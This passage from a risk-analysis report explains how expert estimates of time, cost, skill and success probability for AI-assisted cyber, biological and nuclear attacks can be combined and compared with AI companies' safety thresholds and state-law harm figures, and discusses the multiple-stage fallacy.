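The success curve lets the researchers compare errors in days with errors in percentage points, which would otherwise be difficult. Suppose an expert estimates that half of the participants will have finished a task by day 20 and, in another session, that 60 of 100 will have finished by then. If 35% have actually finished by day 20, her time estimate was off by 15 percentage points and her probability estimate by 25. The researchers can score estimates of cost, attempts and skill in the same way. For example, if she says that one year of experience is enough for half of the participants to succeed, they check what share of the participants with one year of experience succeeded.

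The researchers should report errors in days as well as in percentage points. Where the curve is nearly flat, the share who have finished barely changes over time, so a time estimate can be months off and still score very well in percentage points.

Most tasks should be ones that 20% to 80% of participants complete. When the success rate is around 5%, as in the laboratory trial, even 77 people per group are too few to establish the right answer precisely enough to tell a good forecast from a mediocre one. For tasks that fewer people complete, the researchers could use AI agents, which can repeat a computer task hundreds of times at much lower cost than human volunteers. With ten experts and 20 tasks, they would have 200 ranges for each quantity and could check how many contain the true value. The ranges would provide less evidence than 200 independent tests, because all ten experts may be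 wrong about the same task for the same reason.

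## Which quantities match actor tiers and safety thresholds

An analyst can compare an estimate of time or cost directly with RAND's tiers, because each tier has a stated staff, duration and budget. Using probabilities of success takes more work, because experts have to estimate a separate one for each tier. The thresholds in companies' safety policies are harder to match with any of the five quantities. Most describe a kind of person an AI system could help, or something the system can do by itself, and few contain a number.

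### Comparing a step with a tier's budget

Suppose experts estimate that a step takes six person-months of work and $50,000 of purchases. An OC2 operation has one person, several weeks and up to $10,000. Even ten weeks is only about 2.3 person-months, so OC2 has too little time and money for the step. An OC3 operation has ten people, several months and a budget of $1 million. In three months, ten people can do 30 person-months of work, so OC3 has enough time and money for the step.

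But a tier's budget has to cover the whole operation. An attack with eight such steps would take 48 person-months and $400,000. An OC3 operation could afford the purchases, but its ten people would need almost five months, assuming they can divide the work. If only one person at a time can do it, a single step takes six months regardless of team size.

The time also depends on who does the work. Six person-months might be enough for one of OC3's experienced professionals but far too little for the "broadly capable" person in OC2. Experts who estimate time or cost therefore need to know the tier's skill level, although they can ignore its budget.

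| Quantity | How an analyst can compare it with a tier |
|---|---|
| Time | Compare it with the tier's staff and duration |
| Cost | Compare it with what the other steps leave of the tier's budget |
| Failed attempts | Work out the time and cost of all attempts, then compare those |
| Skill | Compare it with the description of the tier's people, and check time and money separately |
| Probability of success | Ask about each tier separately, with its people, time and money in the question |

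Asking experts about each tier separately requires many more estimates. In SaferAI's ransomware model, each expert would have had to give 250 instead of 50. But the analyst learns what share of each tier would succeed, which comparing budgets cannot show.

### Attackers who need less than the median

The six person-months and $50,000 might be medians for people with OC2 skills, so that half of them would have finished by then. Some would finish much sooner, even though an analyst who compared these medians with the OC2 budget would conclude that the step is out of reach.

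If spending is spread evenly over the work, $10,000 pays for a fifth of the median effort, or 1.2 person-months. In the constant-rate model, the chance of finishing with that much effort is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 13%. If 1,000 OC2 attackers with this budget tried, about 130 would succeed. Even if 20 OC3 groups also tried and all succeeded, most successful attackers would be from OC2.

If the $50,000 is instead the price of one machine that the attacker must buy first, nobody with $10,000 would succeed, although the medians are the same. The elicitor can avoid this problem by asking about the probability of success, such as how many of 100 people would finish within the tier's budget.

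### Current threshold wording

Anthropic's thresholds are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop its framework further.

For Google DeepMind, the table uses the September 2025 wording of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues reproduce in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). A newer version of the framework, 3.1, came out in April 2026. The table's entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft come from a Frontier Model Forum list. That list still includes a cyber threshold that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, so it may also miss changes by other companies.

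| Company and domain | Threshold | Quantity implied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | AI can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | Skill |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team could use AI in place of scarce, world-leading specialists | A skill bottleneck removed |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | AI gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Skill |
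| OpenAI, cyber, High | AI "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | A bottleneck removed, and so the number of attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | The AI system's own success |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | AI helps with high-impact attacks enough "for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Expected harm |
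| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | AI helps actors with low to medium resources enough for the same result | Expected harm from a class of actors |
| Amazon, cyber | AI gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them | Skill |
| Meta, cyber, first of three | AI can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | The AI system's own success |
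| Microsoft, cyber, High | AI gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks to someone with low to medium skill | Skill |

Skill is the most common quantity in the table. To apply a skill threshold, an analyst could ask how many of 100 people with the stated background would succeed, with and without AI. Anthropic's example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics makes the background fairly clear. But the threshold has no time limit or budget, and "significantly" is vague. If AI raised the number who succeed from one to three, the success rate would triple, but the increase would be only two percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what counts as significant.

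Anthropic has already had to rewrite one threshold because of the phrase "significantly help". In April 2026, its threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could give such help to teams with expert support. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found this too broad when it assessed Claude Opus 4.7 that month. Read literally, the threshold covered many existing models, although Anthropic did not think they posed the risk it had in mind.

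The current version is much more specific. It describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at top programmes. The threshold is met if AI lets this team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An expert can judge this more easily than "significant help", but the threshold still depends on whether the team "could" do the work, and the policy doesn't specify a probability of success.

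OpenAI's two capability levels need different kinds of estimate. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. For an existing pathway, experts can compare the cost or probability with and without AI. A new pathway has no earlier cost, and its earlier probability is zero, so experts can't express AI's effect as a ratio and can only estimate the cost or probability with AI.

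The cyber and weapons thresholds in the table include no figures for cost or time, but companies use both in their thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's applies, among other cases, if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what they cost. OpenAI's applies if, for several months, AI cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

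Numbers like these make thresholds easier to compare. Anthropic's second test requires the rate of AI progress to double, which adds 12 months' worth of progress over a year. The other company's threshold is five times the normal rate for "several months". At that rate, each month adds four extra months' worth of progress, so three months add 12. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the two thresholds as equivalent if "several months" means three and both start from the same normal rate.

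A company can also use one quantity to set the threshold and another to decide what to do once a model crosses it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is about skill. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that the developer show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This second quantity is a probability, which depends on how many people have the skill, how many would misuse it, and how well the safeguards work.

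### The harm figures in two state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws cover risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the damage has to come from a single incident.

These figures set how bad an event must be, but not how likely. A $2 billion incident would be well above the threshold, even if a 1% annual chance of it amounts to an expected harm of only $20 million a year. Two hundred separate $10 million incidents also total $2 billion, but each is far below the threshold. An analyst who wants to know whether AI makes a catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it, more likely therefore needs the probability of a single large incident, which an estimate of total yearly damage cannot provide.

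SB 53 also makes the wording of companies' own policies legally important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The law sets no shared standard that companies could be fined for missing. A vague threshold is therefore harder to enforce. Anthropic does not use the law's definition of catastrophic risk in its policy and addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

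Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and none reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm that it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, which favours quantitative risk models, so their scoring reflects that preference.

### Turning thresholds into expected harm

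Anterola and colleagues try to put these thresholds on one scale. Like SaferAI, they calculate expected yearly harm for each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. They add up the harm that AI adds across all types of attack, then multiply the total by a factor for how widely available the AI system is. This factor is 1 for an ordinary public service and 2 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

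Their cyber model starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack and estimate what would happen if a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were publicly available. The table shows four of the ten types.

| Type of attack | Added attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
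|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks through a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7.2 million |

All ten types together add $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of this comes from common attacks such as phishing, and only 0.4% from the most advanced attacks. Anterola and colleagues stress that the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions and that they chose the baseline values to make the total $500 billion.

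The total is far above $1 billion, but as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that AI would cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Only two types of attack have an average harm above $1 billion. In the model, AI would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two types per year, or one every 380 years. The expected harm is therefore very high, but AI adds very little to the probability of the kind of incident the law describes, at least if each attack causes roughly the average harm for its type.

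The baseline for these rare attacks also looks much too high. It includes 1.2 successful attacks per year that each cause $10 billion in damage. That is about as much as NotPetya caused in 2017, and Halstead and Righetti think NotPetya and WannaCry were plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever.

The model applies the new probability of success only to added attempts, so it may leave out a large part of AI's effect on existing attackers. For ransomware against large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts with a 50% chance of success. If AI raised the chance to 60% for those attempts too, 5,000 more would succeed, adding $20 billion to the $12 billion in the table.

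### Probabilities without an attacker

Anterola and colleagues state that the step probabilities in their cyber model are not conditioned on the attacker's tier. They assign each type of attack to one of five tiers adapted from RAND's, but the target changes along with the tier. The chance of gaining initial access is 40% for low-skill phishing and 10% for strategic attacks by the most capable tier, presumably because those attackers choose much harder targets. The model does not estimate how likely a low-skilled attacker is to break into a large company.

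Thresholds about novices require a separate estimate of novices' chance of success. Without one, the model could not represent a case where AI doubled a novice's chance of success against a large company but did not help experienced gangs.

The 60% for ransomware is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. Because it doesn't describe a human attacker, the risk model uses the same figure whether a novice or an expert is in charge. Anterola and colleagues also calculate a chance of success from SaferAI's estimates for the separate steps and get 8.4%. They consider the sevenfold gap an open problem. With the lower figure, the two types of attack that use the 60% would add $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

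### A floor for cyber but not yet for biology

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold that would apply to every company. A company would have to add safeguards once its model can complete The Last Ones, a cyber range, from start to finish with 100 million tokens. They chose this range because it covers a long attack, AISI has used it on successive models, and no model had completed it before 2026.

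Anterola and colleagues write that the floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed, since it rests on the step from no completions to some. That step makes a modest difference in the harm calculation. A model that never completes the range still adds $49.9 billion, compared with $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. The calculation therefore gives little reason to put the floor at the first completion rather than somewhere else.

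The rule for a completion is also less cautious than it seems. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they use, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs, which they do want testers to fix in advance. A model with a true success rate of 5% would meet the requirement in 40% of ten-run tests and in over 99% of hundred-run tests. A stricter rule could require the lower end to be above, for example, 5%.

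The floor is also already out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded in every completed run on a harder AISI range, so the first completion of The Last Ones no longer separates the leading models. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this and suggest higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets, but they do not set exact values.

For biology, they could only outline a floor for later use, because the evidence needed to apply one does not exist yet. They found no test that covers the whole pathway, that other organisations have validated, and that the best models have not yet mastered. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, while the stages that now stop most attackers involve physical materials and hands-on skill. Large improvements in knowledge may therefore barely change the chance of completing an attack.

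Anthropic's trials cover more of the pathway, but other organisations cannot repeat them. People's written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials used small samples and had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A score twice as high also does not mean an attacker is twice as likely to succeed.

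The number of attempts and the harm from a success are no easier to estimate, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is no useful record of either. Cybersecurity analysts can correct a bad estimate when new incident data come in, but estimates for biological attacks would remain expert judgments, however carefully an elicitor collected them. In the biological model, unlike the cyber one, experts estimate probabilities for a stated tier of attacker.

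Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological floor based on expert estimates of AI's effect on each stage. An analyst would simulate many combinations of these estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set value, such as a doubling of the probability of success, and if AI also helped with the physical and hands-on stages.

This rule depends heavily on how uncertain the experts are. If they thought AI most likely had no effect but saw an 11% chance that it more than doubled the probability, the model would cross the floor. If a more confident panel's best guess was that AI multiplied the probability by 1.5, the model might not cross it. That may be reasonable for a very severe risk, but it would give developers a reason to prefer confident experts.

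### Capability wording and risk wording

The Frontier Model Forum prefers to describe what an AI system can do because developers can test it. It accepts that risk estimates more directly measure what matters, but considers them hard to make reliably. Anterola and colleagues argue that expected harm is the better common scale, because two companies with different capability thresholds cannot otherwise tell whose is stricter.

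A capability threshold also allows faster decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company decided it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming Astra model. Even a modest expert elicitation would have taken longer than those tests. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on the model. On September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards as its first model to reach the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

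However, a test of the AI system alone does not show how much harm it will do once people can use it. In Anterola and colleagues' model, a system as capable as Mythos Preview adds $135.8 billion a year in harm if anyone can download it, but only $0.32 billion if the company gives access only to vetted customers. They guessed the factors behind these figures and cite no data for them, but the principle that harm depends on who has access is sound. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether thresholds should cover small amounts of help to many novices, or only help that lets one attacker carry out a very large attack. A risk estimate that includes the number of attempts accounts for the first kind of help, which a test of one user's success would miss.

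Companies can combine the two approaches by using a risk model to choose a capability threshold and then testing for that capability. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, for example, the condition was that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop elite exploits with AI. Under their risk model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm attack. The median respondents also thought it would roughly triple the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. A developer who considers that too much risk can then test for the capability without repeating the survey for each model. The condition would still need revising as defences improve.

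In April 2026, two similar models fell under very different rules. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber capability and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that their floor would have applied to both models. Anthropic never released a version of Mythos to the public without strong safeguards, but because the policy had no threshold, outsiders had no stated standard for checking that decision.

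### Crossing a cost threshold and missing a probability threshold

Suppose one policy sets a threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and another sets one at a rise of 10 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. An attempt costs $500,000, of which $460,000 pays specialists to build a tool. An AI system can build the tool for $5,000, so an attempt now costs $45,000. This is an 11-fold cut, so the system crosses the cost threshold.

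An OC2 operation has only $10,000 and still can't afford an attempt, so its chance of success remains zero. An OC3 operation could already afford one, but succeeded only 5% of the time because a later step usually failed. The AI system doesn't help with that step, so the chance per attempt is still 5%. The system therefore doesn't reach the probability threshold for either tier.

The result may change if the policy refers to the chance of success within OC3's whole budget of $1 million. That budget used to pay for two attempts and now pays for 22. If the attempts are independent and there is enough time for all of them, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 68%, far more than the threshold requires. But if the later step needs a skill that only one group in 20 has, 5% of groups succeed however many attempts they can afford.

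Another AI system might raise an attempt's chance of success from 5% to 20% without changing its $500,000 cost. The system would cross the probability threshold for OC3. The average cost per success would fall only fourfold, from $10 million to $2.5 million, so the system would miss the cost threshold whether that threshold applies to the cost per attempt or per success.

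## How estimates for single steps are combined into one for the whole attack

To judge whether a whole attack crosses a threshold, an analyst has to combine the experts' estimates for its steps, multiplying probabilities of success and adding times and costs. Experts can easily make the mistake of assuming that each step can use the whole budget, or of forgetting that attackers who reach a late step are usually more capable than those who started. The second mistake can make an attack look ten times less likely to succeed than it is.

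### A rule for each quantity

| Quantity | When the attack needs every step | When any one of several ways is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Multiply the probabilities, each given success at all earlier steps | Subtract the chance that every way fails from 1 |
| Time | Add the times of steps done in turn; take the longest of steps done at once | Take the shortest of the ways tried at once |
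| Cost | Add the costs | Take the cheapest way, plus the cost of any that failed first |
| Failed attempts | Add the failures, if a failure only means repeating that step | Count the failures on every way tried |
| Skill | Take the highest level and list every speciality | Take the way that needs the least |

The average time for a series of steps is the sum of the steps' average times, but medians can't be added this way. In the constant-rate model, a step that takes 30 days on average has a median of just under 21 days. Three such steps in a row take 90 days on average, with a median of 80 days. Adding the three medians would give only 62 days, and about a third of actors would finish within that time.

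Two steps done at the same time take longer to finish, on average, than either step alone. Suppose two people each start one of these 30-day steps on the same day. The first success comes after 15 days on average, because either person could succeed first. The other step then takes another 30 days on average, because in this model past work doesn't bring success any closer. Finishing both steps takes 45 days on average.

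To combine the estimates, the analyst has to know what happens after a failed attempt. If an actor succeeds on 20% of attempts at each of three steps and can repeat a failed step, the attack takes 15 attempts on average. If every failure sends the actor back to the first step, it takes 155.

An estimate of the skill needed for a whole attack has to list the kinds of skill required as well as the level. If one part of a telescope project needs an optician with three years of experience and another needs a machinist with ten, summarizing the requirement as "ten years" leaves out the optician. A lone attacker needs all the skills that a team could recruit different people for, so far fewer people may be able to complete the whole attack alone than any one of its steps.

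Uplift also combines differently for probabilities and costs. If AI multiplies the probability of success at each of five steps by 1.2, the attack becomes about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. If AI cuts the cost of each step by 20%, the cost of the whole attack falls by 20%, however many steps there are.

### Planning networks for time and cost

Most large projects mix steps done one after another with steps done at the same time. In the late 1950s the US Navy developed a method for planning such projects, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), for its Polaris missile programme. The planner draws a network that shows which tasks must finish before others can start, and collects a lowest, most likely and highest time for each task. The average time for a task is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the same average for quantities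 without an upper limit, such as the number of attacks.

Suppose the amateur astronomer expects the mirror to take between 12 and 40 weeks, most likely 20. The formula gives an average of 22 weeks. A friend builds the mount at the same time, which takes 10 to 38 weeks, most likely 18, for an average of 20. Assembling the telescope takes another two weeks. The longest chain of tasks, called the critical path, runs through the mirror and takes 24 weeks. To get the total cost, the planner adds up the costs of all the tasks, whether or not they are on the critical path.

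The 24-week estimate is too short because the mount will sometimes take longer than the mirror. If the two times are independent, the project takes about 26 weeks on average. The error grows when more tasks run side by side. Planners can avoid it by simulating the whole network of tasks many times.

The network also shows where faster work would help. If an AI system halved the time for the mount, the friend would save ten weeks of work, but the critical path would still take 24 weeks. If it halved the time for the mirror, the critical path would drop to 22 weeks rather than 13, because the mount would become the slower task. An analyst who added up the time saved on each step of an attack would therefore get a fair measure of the labour saved but would overstate how much sooner the attacker could finish.

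### One budget shared by all the steps

Suppose an attack has three steps in a row, each taking 30 days on average, again at a constant rate, and the actor has 90 days for the whole attack. An expert told only about one step and the 90-day limit would correctly estimate that 95% of actors finish that step in time. Multiplying three such estimates gives 86%, but this allows 90 days for each step, or 270 days in total.

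Giving each step its own 30 days is no better. The chance of finishing one step in 30 days is 63%, and multiplying the chances for the three steps gives 25%. This is too low because an actor who finishes one step early can spend the remaining days on the next.

The true figure is 58%. An actor who always had another step to do would complete three steps in 90 days on average. The chance of completing none is 5%, the chance of completing exactly one is 15%, and the chance of completing exactly two is 22%, which leaves 58% for three or more. The same problem arises when steps share a limited number of attempts.

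| How the analyst treats the budget | Three 30-day steps, 90 days in total | Three steps with a 20% chance per attempt, nine attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each step gets the whole budget | 86% | 65% |
| Each step gets a third | 25% | 12% |
| The steps share the budget (correct) | 58% | 26% |

Multiplication still works if each question accounts for the time that earlier steps have used. Of the actors, 95% finish the first step within the 90 days, 84% of those also finish the second in time, and 72% of those finish the third, which gives 58% for all three steps. But an expert would find these questions hard, because she has to guess how many days the earlier steps took. It is easier to ask for two or three points on each step's success curve and let a computer add up the times.

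If a question names only an actor tier, experts may assume that the attacker can use its full time and budget on every step. An OC3 operation, for example, has several months and up to $1 million. If an expert allots all of that to each of the 11 tactics in SaferAI's ransomware model, the product of the estimates will be too high.

### Attackers who get past the early steps

Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the actors who try it are capable and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average chance of success at any step, over all actors, is 50%, and multiplying five of these averages gives 3%. But the true chance that an actor completes the attack is 30%, because capable actors complete all five steps 59% of the time and the others almost never do.

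The averages are wrong for later steps because the first step removes most of the weak actors. Capable actors make up 90% of those who complete the first step and almost 99% of those who complete the first two. Someone who reaches the last step therefore has a 90% chance of completing it, not 50%.

| Step | Average over all actors | Given success at the step before | Given success at all earlier steps |
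|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| All five | 3% | 23% | 30% |

SaferAI asks for the kind of estimate in the third column. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning each tactic only on the one before is equivalent to conditioning it on all the earlier ones, because every tactic in their models is necessary and an attacker who fails at any of them cannot succeed overall. But this does not follow. Every step in this example is also necessary, and the shortcut gives 23% instead of 30%.

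The shortcut works if attackers have to complete the steps in order, because the third and fourth columns are then identical. An expert who imagines an attacker halfway through an attack probably assumes this anyway, but it is safest to state the assumption in the question.

Murray and colleagues add that their estimates also depend on the AI system's benchmark score, which accounts for some of the connection between steps. A better system may well raise the chances of success at several steps together. However, all attackers in a scenario have the same system, so the score cannot account for differences in their skill. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes how to include the attacker's skill as a common cause of success at several steps. The analyst calculates the whole attack separately for each skill level, then averages the results. Murray and colleagues left this out of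 their cyber models for simplicity.

A running count achieves much the same without any modelling. The elicitor asks how many of 100 actors complete the first step, then how many of those complete the second, and so on. In the example, the answers would be 50, 41, 37, 33 and 30. Experts can see at each step that they are judging a smaller and more capable group.

Ignoring differences in skill can distort the estimated uplift even more than the estimated baseline. Suppose AI raises the weak actors' chance at each step from 10% to 50% and does nothing for the capable ones. The average per step rises from 50% to 70%, and multiplying the averages gives a more than fivefold increase in the attack's chance of success, from 3% to 17%. The true chance rises only from 30% to 31%, because an actor with a 50% chance at each of five steps still nearly always fails.

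Anterola and colleagues define each probability in their cyber model as conditional on success at all earlier phases. Multiplying such probabilities follows from the laws of probability, as they note, and does not require assuming that only the latest step matters. But they acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages and do not condition on the attacker's tier. If an analyst takes the numbers for different steps from sources that measured each step separately, those numbers are not necessarily conditional on earlier success, even if the model defines them that way. This may partly explain why their step estimates multiplied to 8.4% while an AI model completed 60% of its runs on a whole cyber range, although the range also had no active defenders.

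### Alternative techniques

SaferAI breaks some tactics down into techniques, the specific methods that attackers use, and combines these with one of three rules. Under AND, the attacker must succeed at every technique. Under OR, the attacker can try every technique and needs to succeed at only one. Under CHOICE, the attacker can try only one technique and must succeed at it, for example because using the first would expose the attacker.

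If two techniques succeed 30% and 20% of the time and are independent, AND gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% and OR gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 44%. CHOICE gives 25% if half of the attackers pick each technique, and 30% if they all know which is better. AI could therefore raise the chance of success just by giving good advice about which technique to use.

An analyst who ignores differences in skill will underestimate how often attacks with many necessary steps succeed and overestimate the benefit of having alternatives. In the group where half of the actors succeed 90% of the time and half 10%, the OR formula for two techniques gives 1 − 0.5² = 75%. The true figure is 59%, because a weak actor who fails at one technique will probably fail at the other too.

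The OR formula overstates the chance of success when two routes share a step. Suppose each route starts with its own step, which succeeds 60% of the time, and both end with the same step, which has a 50% chance of working for both routes and otherwise fails for both. Each route succeeds 30% of the time, so the OR formula gives 51%. The correct figure is 42%, which is the chance that at least one first step succeeds (84%) times the chance that the shared step works (50%). Murray and colleagues also advise calculating shared steps directly.

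Analysts often add a "leak" term to the OR formula to cover routes they did not think of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that their list of routes may be incomplete. With a 10% leak, the 44% above would become about 50%.

### Drawing all the numbers from one expert

Each expert gives a range and a best guess, and combining only the best guesses loses information. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value, because research suggests that experts tend to report this. The sum of most likely values can differ from the average total. The astronomer's most likely time for the mirror is 20 weeks and her average is 22, so ten similar tasks in a row would take 220 weeks on average, not the 200 weeks found by adding the most likely times.

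SaferAI therefore fits a probability distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total risk. The results form a distribution for the total risk.

Drawing every factor in a run from the same expert matters because an expert who gives high estimates for one factor may also give high ones for others. Suppose one expert gives attackers an 80% chance at each of two steps and another gives them 20% at each. The first believes the attack succeeds 64% of the time and the second 4%, an average of 34%. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each step, half of the runs would combine 80% with 20% to give 16%, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 25%. Using one expert per run also helps when experts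 imagine different methods for a step, because each run then uses one person's picture of the attack.

This also keeps disagreements visible in the result. In the ransomware model, the average total risk from the human experts was higher than the middle half of the simulated results, so a small share of very high results must have pulled it up. A single expert with extreme views could have caused this, since each of the nine experts supplies about 11% of the runs. Readers need the median as well as the average to notice the skew.

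The simulated distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. If an attack has a 20% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the average is $2 billion a year, but the actual damage in any year is either nothing or $10 billion. The distribution would be a range around $2 billion. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling such events separately.

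### The dispute over long chains

Researchers on nuclear terrorism have reached very different answers by combining steps. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports expert estimates of the yearly probability of an attack that range from one in three billion, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, by Graham Allison. The gap may be smaller, because another author cites the same book by Allison for an estimate over a decade, and an even chance over ten years is about 7% a year. Allison's estimate would still be more than a hundred million times Mueller's.

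Mueller's argument depends on the number of steps in an attack. As Kwok explains in a University of Ottawa paper, Mueller draws on work by Michael Levi that describes 20 steps, with failure at any one ending the plot. Each step may be possible, but completing all of them may be close to impossible. The chance of completing all 20 depends heavily on the chance at each step, as the table shows for equally hard steps.

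| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 33% | About 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

An expert might consider both 80% and 95% reasonable for a determined group's chance of success at each step once it has come a long way, yet the resulting estimates for the whole attack differ thirtyfold. Counting the steps therefore shows little until somebody has justified the probability of each step for a group that has completed all the earlier ones.

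Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, uses a much shorter chain and includes alternative routes and repeated attempts. A group picks one of four ways to acquire what it needs, which is a CHOICE in SaferAI's terms. The average success rate across the four, weighted by how often groups pick each, is 20%. Two later stages succeed 40% and 70% of the time, so the probability that an attempt leads to an attack is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6%. Bunn assumes two groups that each have a 30% yearly chance of making an attempt, for an average of six attempts in ten years. The chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.944⁶, or 29%.

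Bunn offers these inputs as one plausible set and stresses that the uncertainties are very large. Counting repeated attempts is reasonable, because one failed plot doesn't rule out later ones. But if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, the combined probability remains small. Six attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each have about a six-in-a-million chance together. Mueller and Bunn therefore disagree mainly about how likely a single attempt is to succeed, and much less about how often groups will try.

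The calculation for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 5.6% mostly reflects doubt about whether any such group could succeed at all, making six attempts raises the chance of success only slightly. Groups and the people trying to stop them also learn from earlier failures, so the chance may rise or fall from one attempt to the next.

Another of Bunn's examples shows how easily the units get mixed up. He reports that a policy that removes 20% of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But he applies the 40% reduction to the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% probability per attempt, and then accounts for the number of attempts a second time. Correcting this while keeping his inputs gives a ten-year risk of about 15%, which is half the original risk rather than a third.

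### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying the six probabilities gives less than 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied about 75%.

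Yudkowsky sees three faults in such arguments. People multiply the probabilities they assign today, when they should imagine how their beliefs would change if every earlier stage had succeeded. They avoid high probabilities because these sound overconfident. They also treat stages as necessary when there are other ways to reach the goal.

The reference page *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the second fault with a market price. A 75% chance of the nomination meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone unwilling to give probabilities that high can make almost anything look improbable by adding more stages. If the true chance at each of 20 steps is 95% and a cautious expert always says 85%, the product is 4% instead of 36%.

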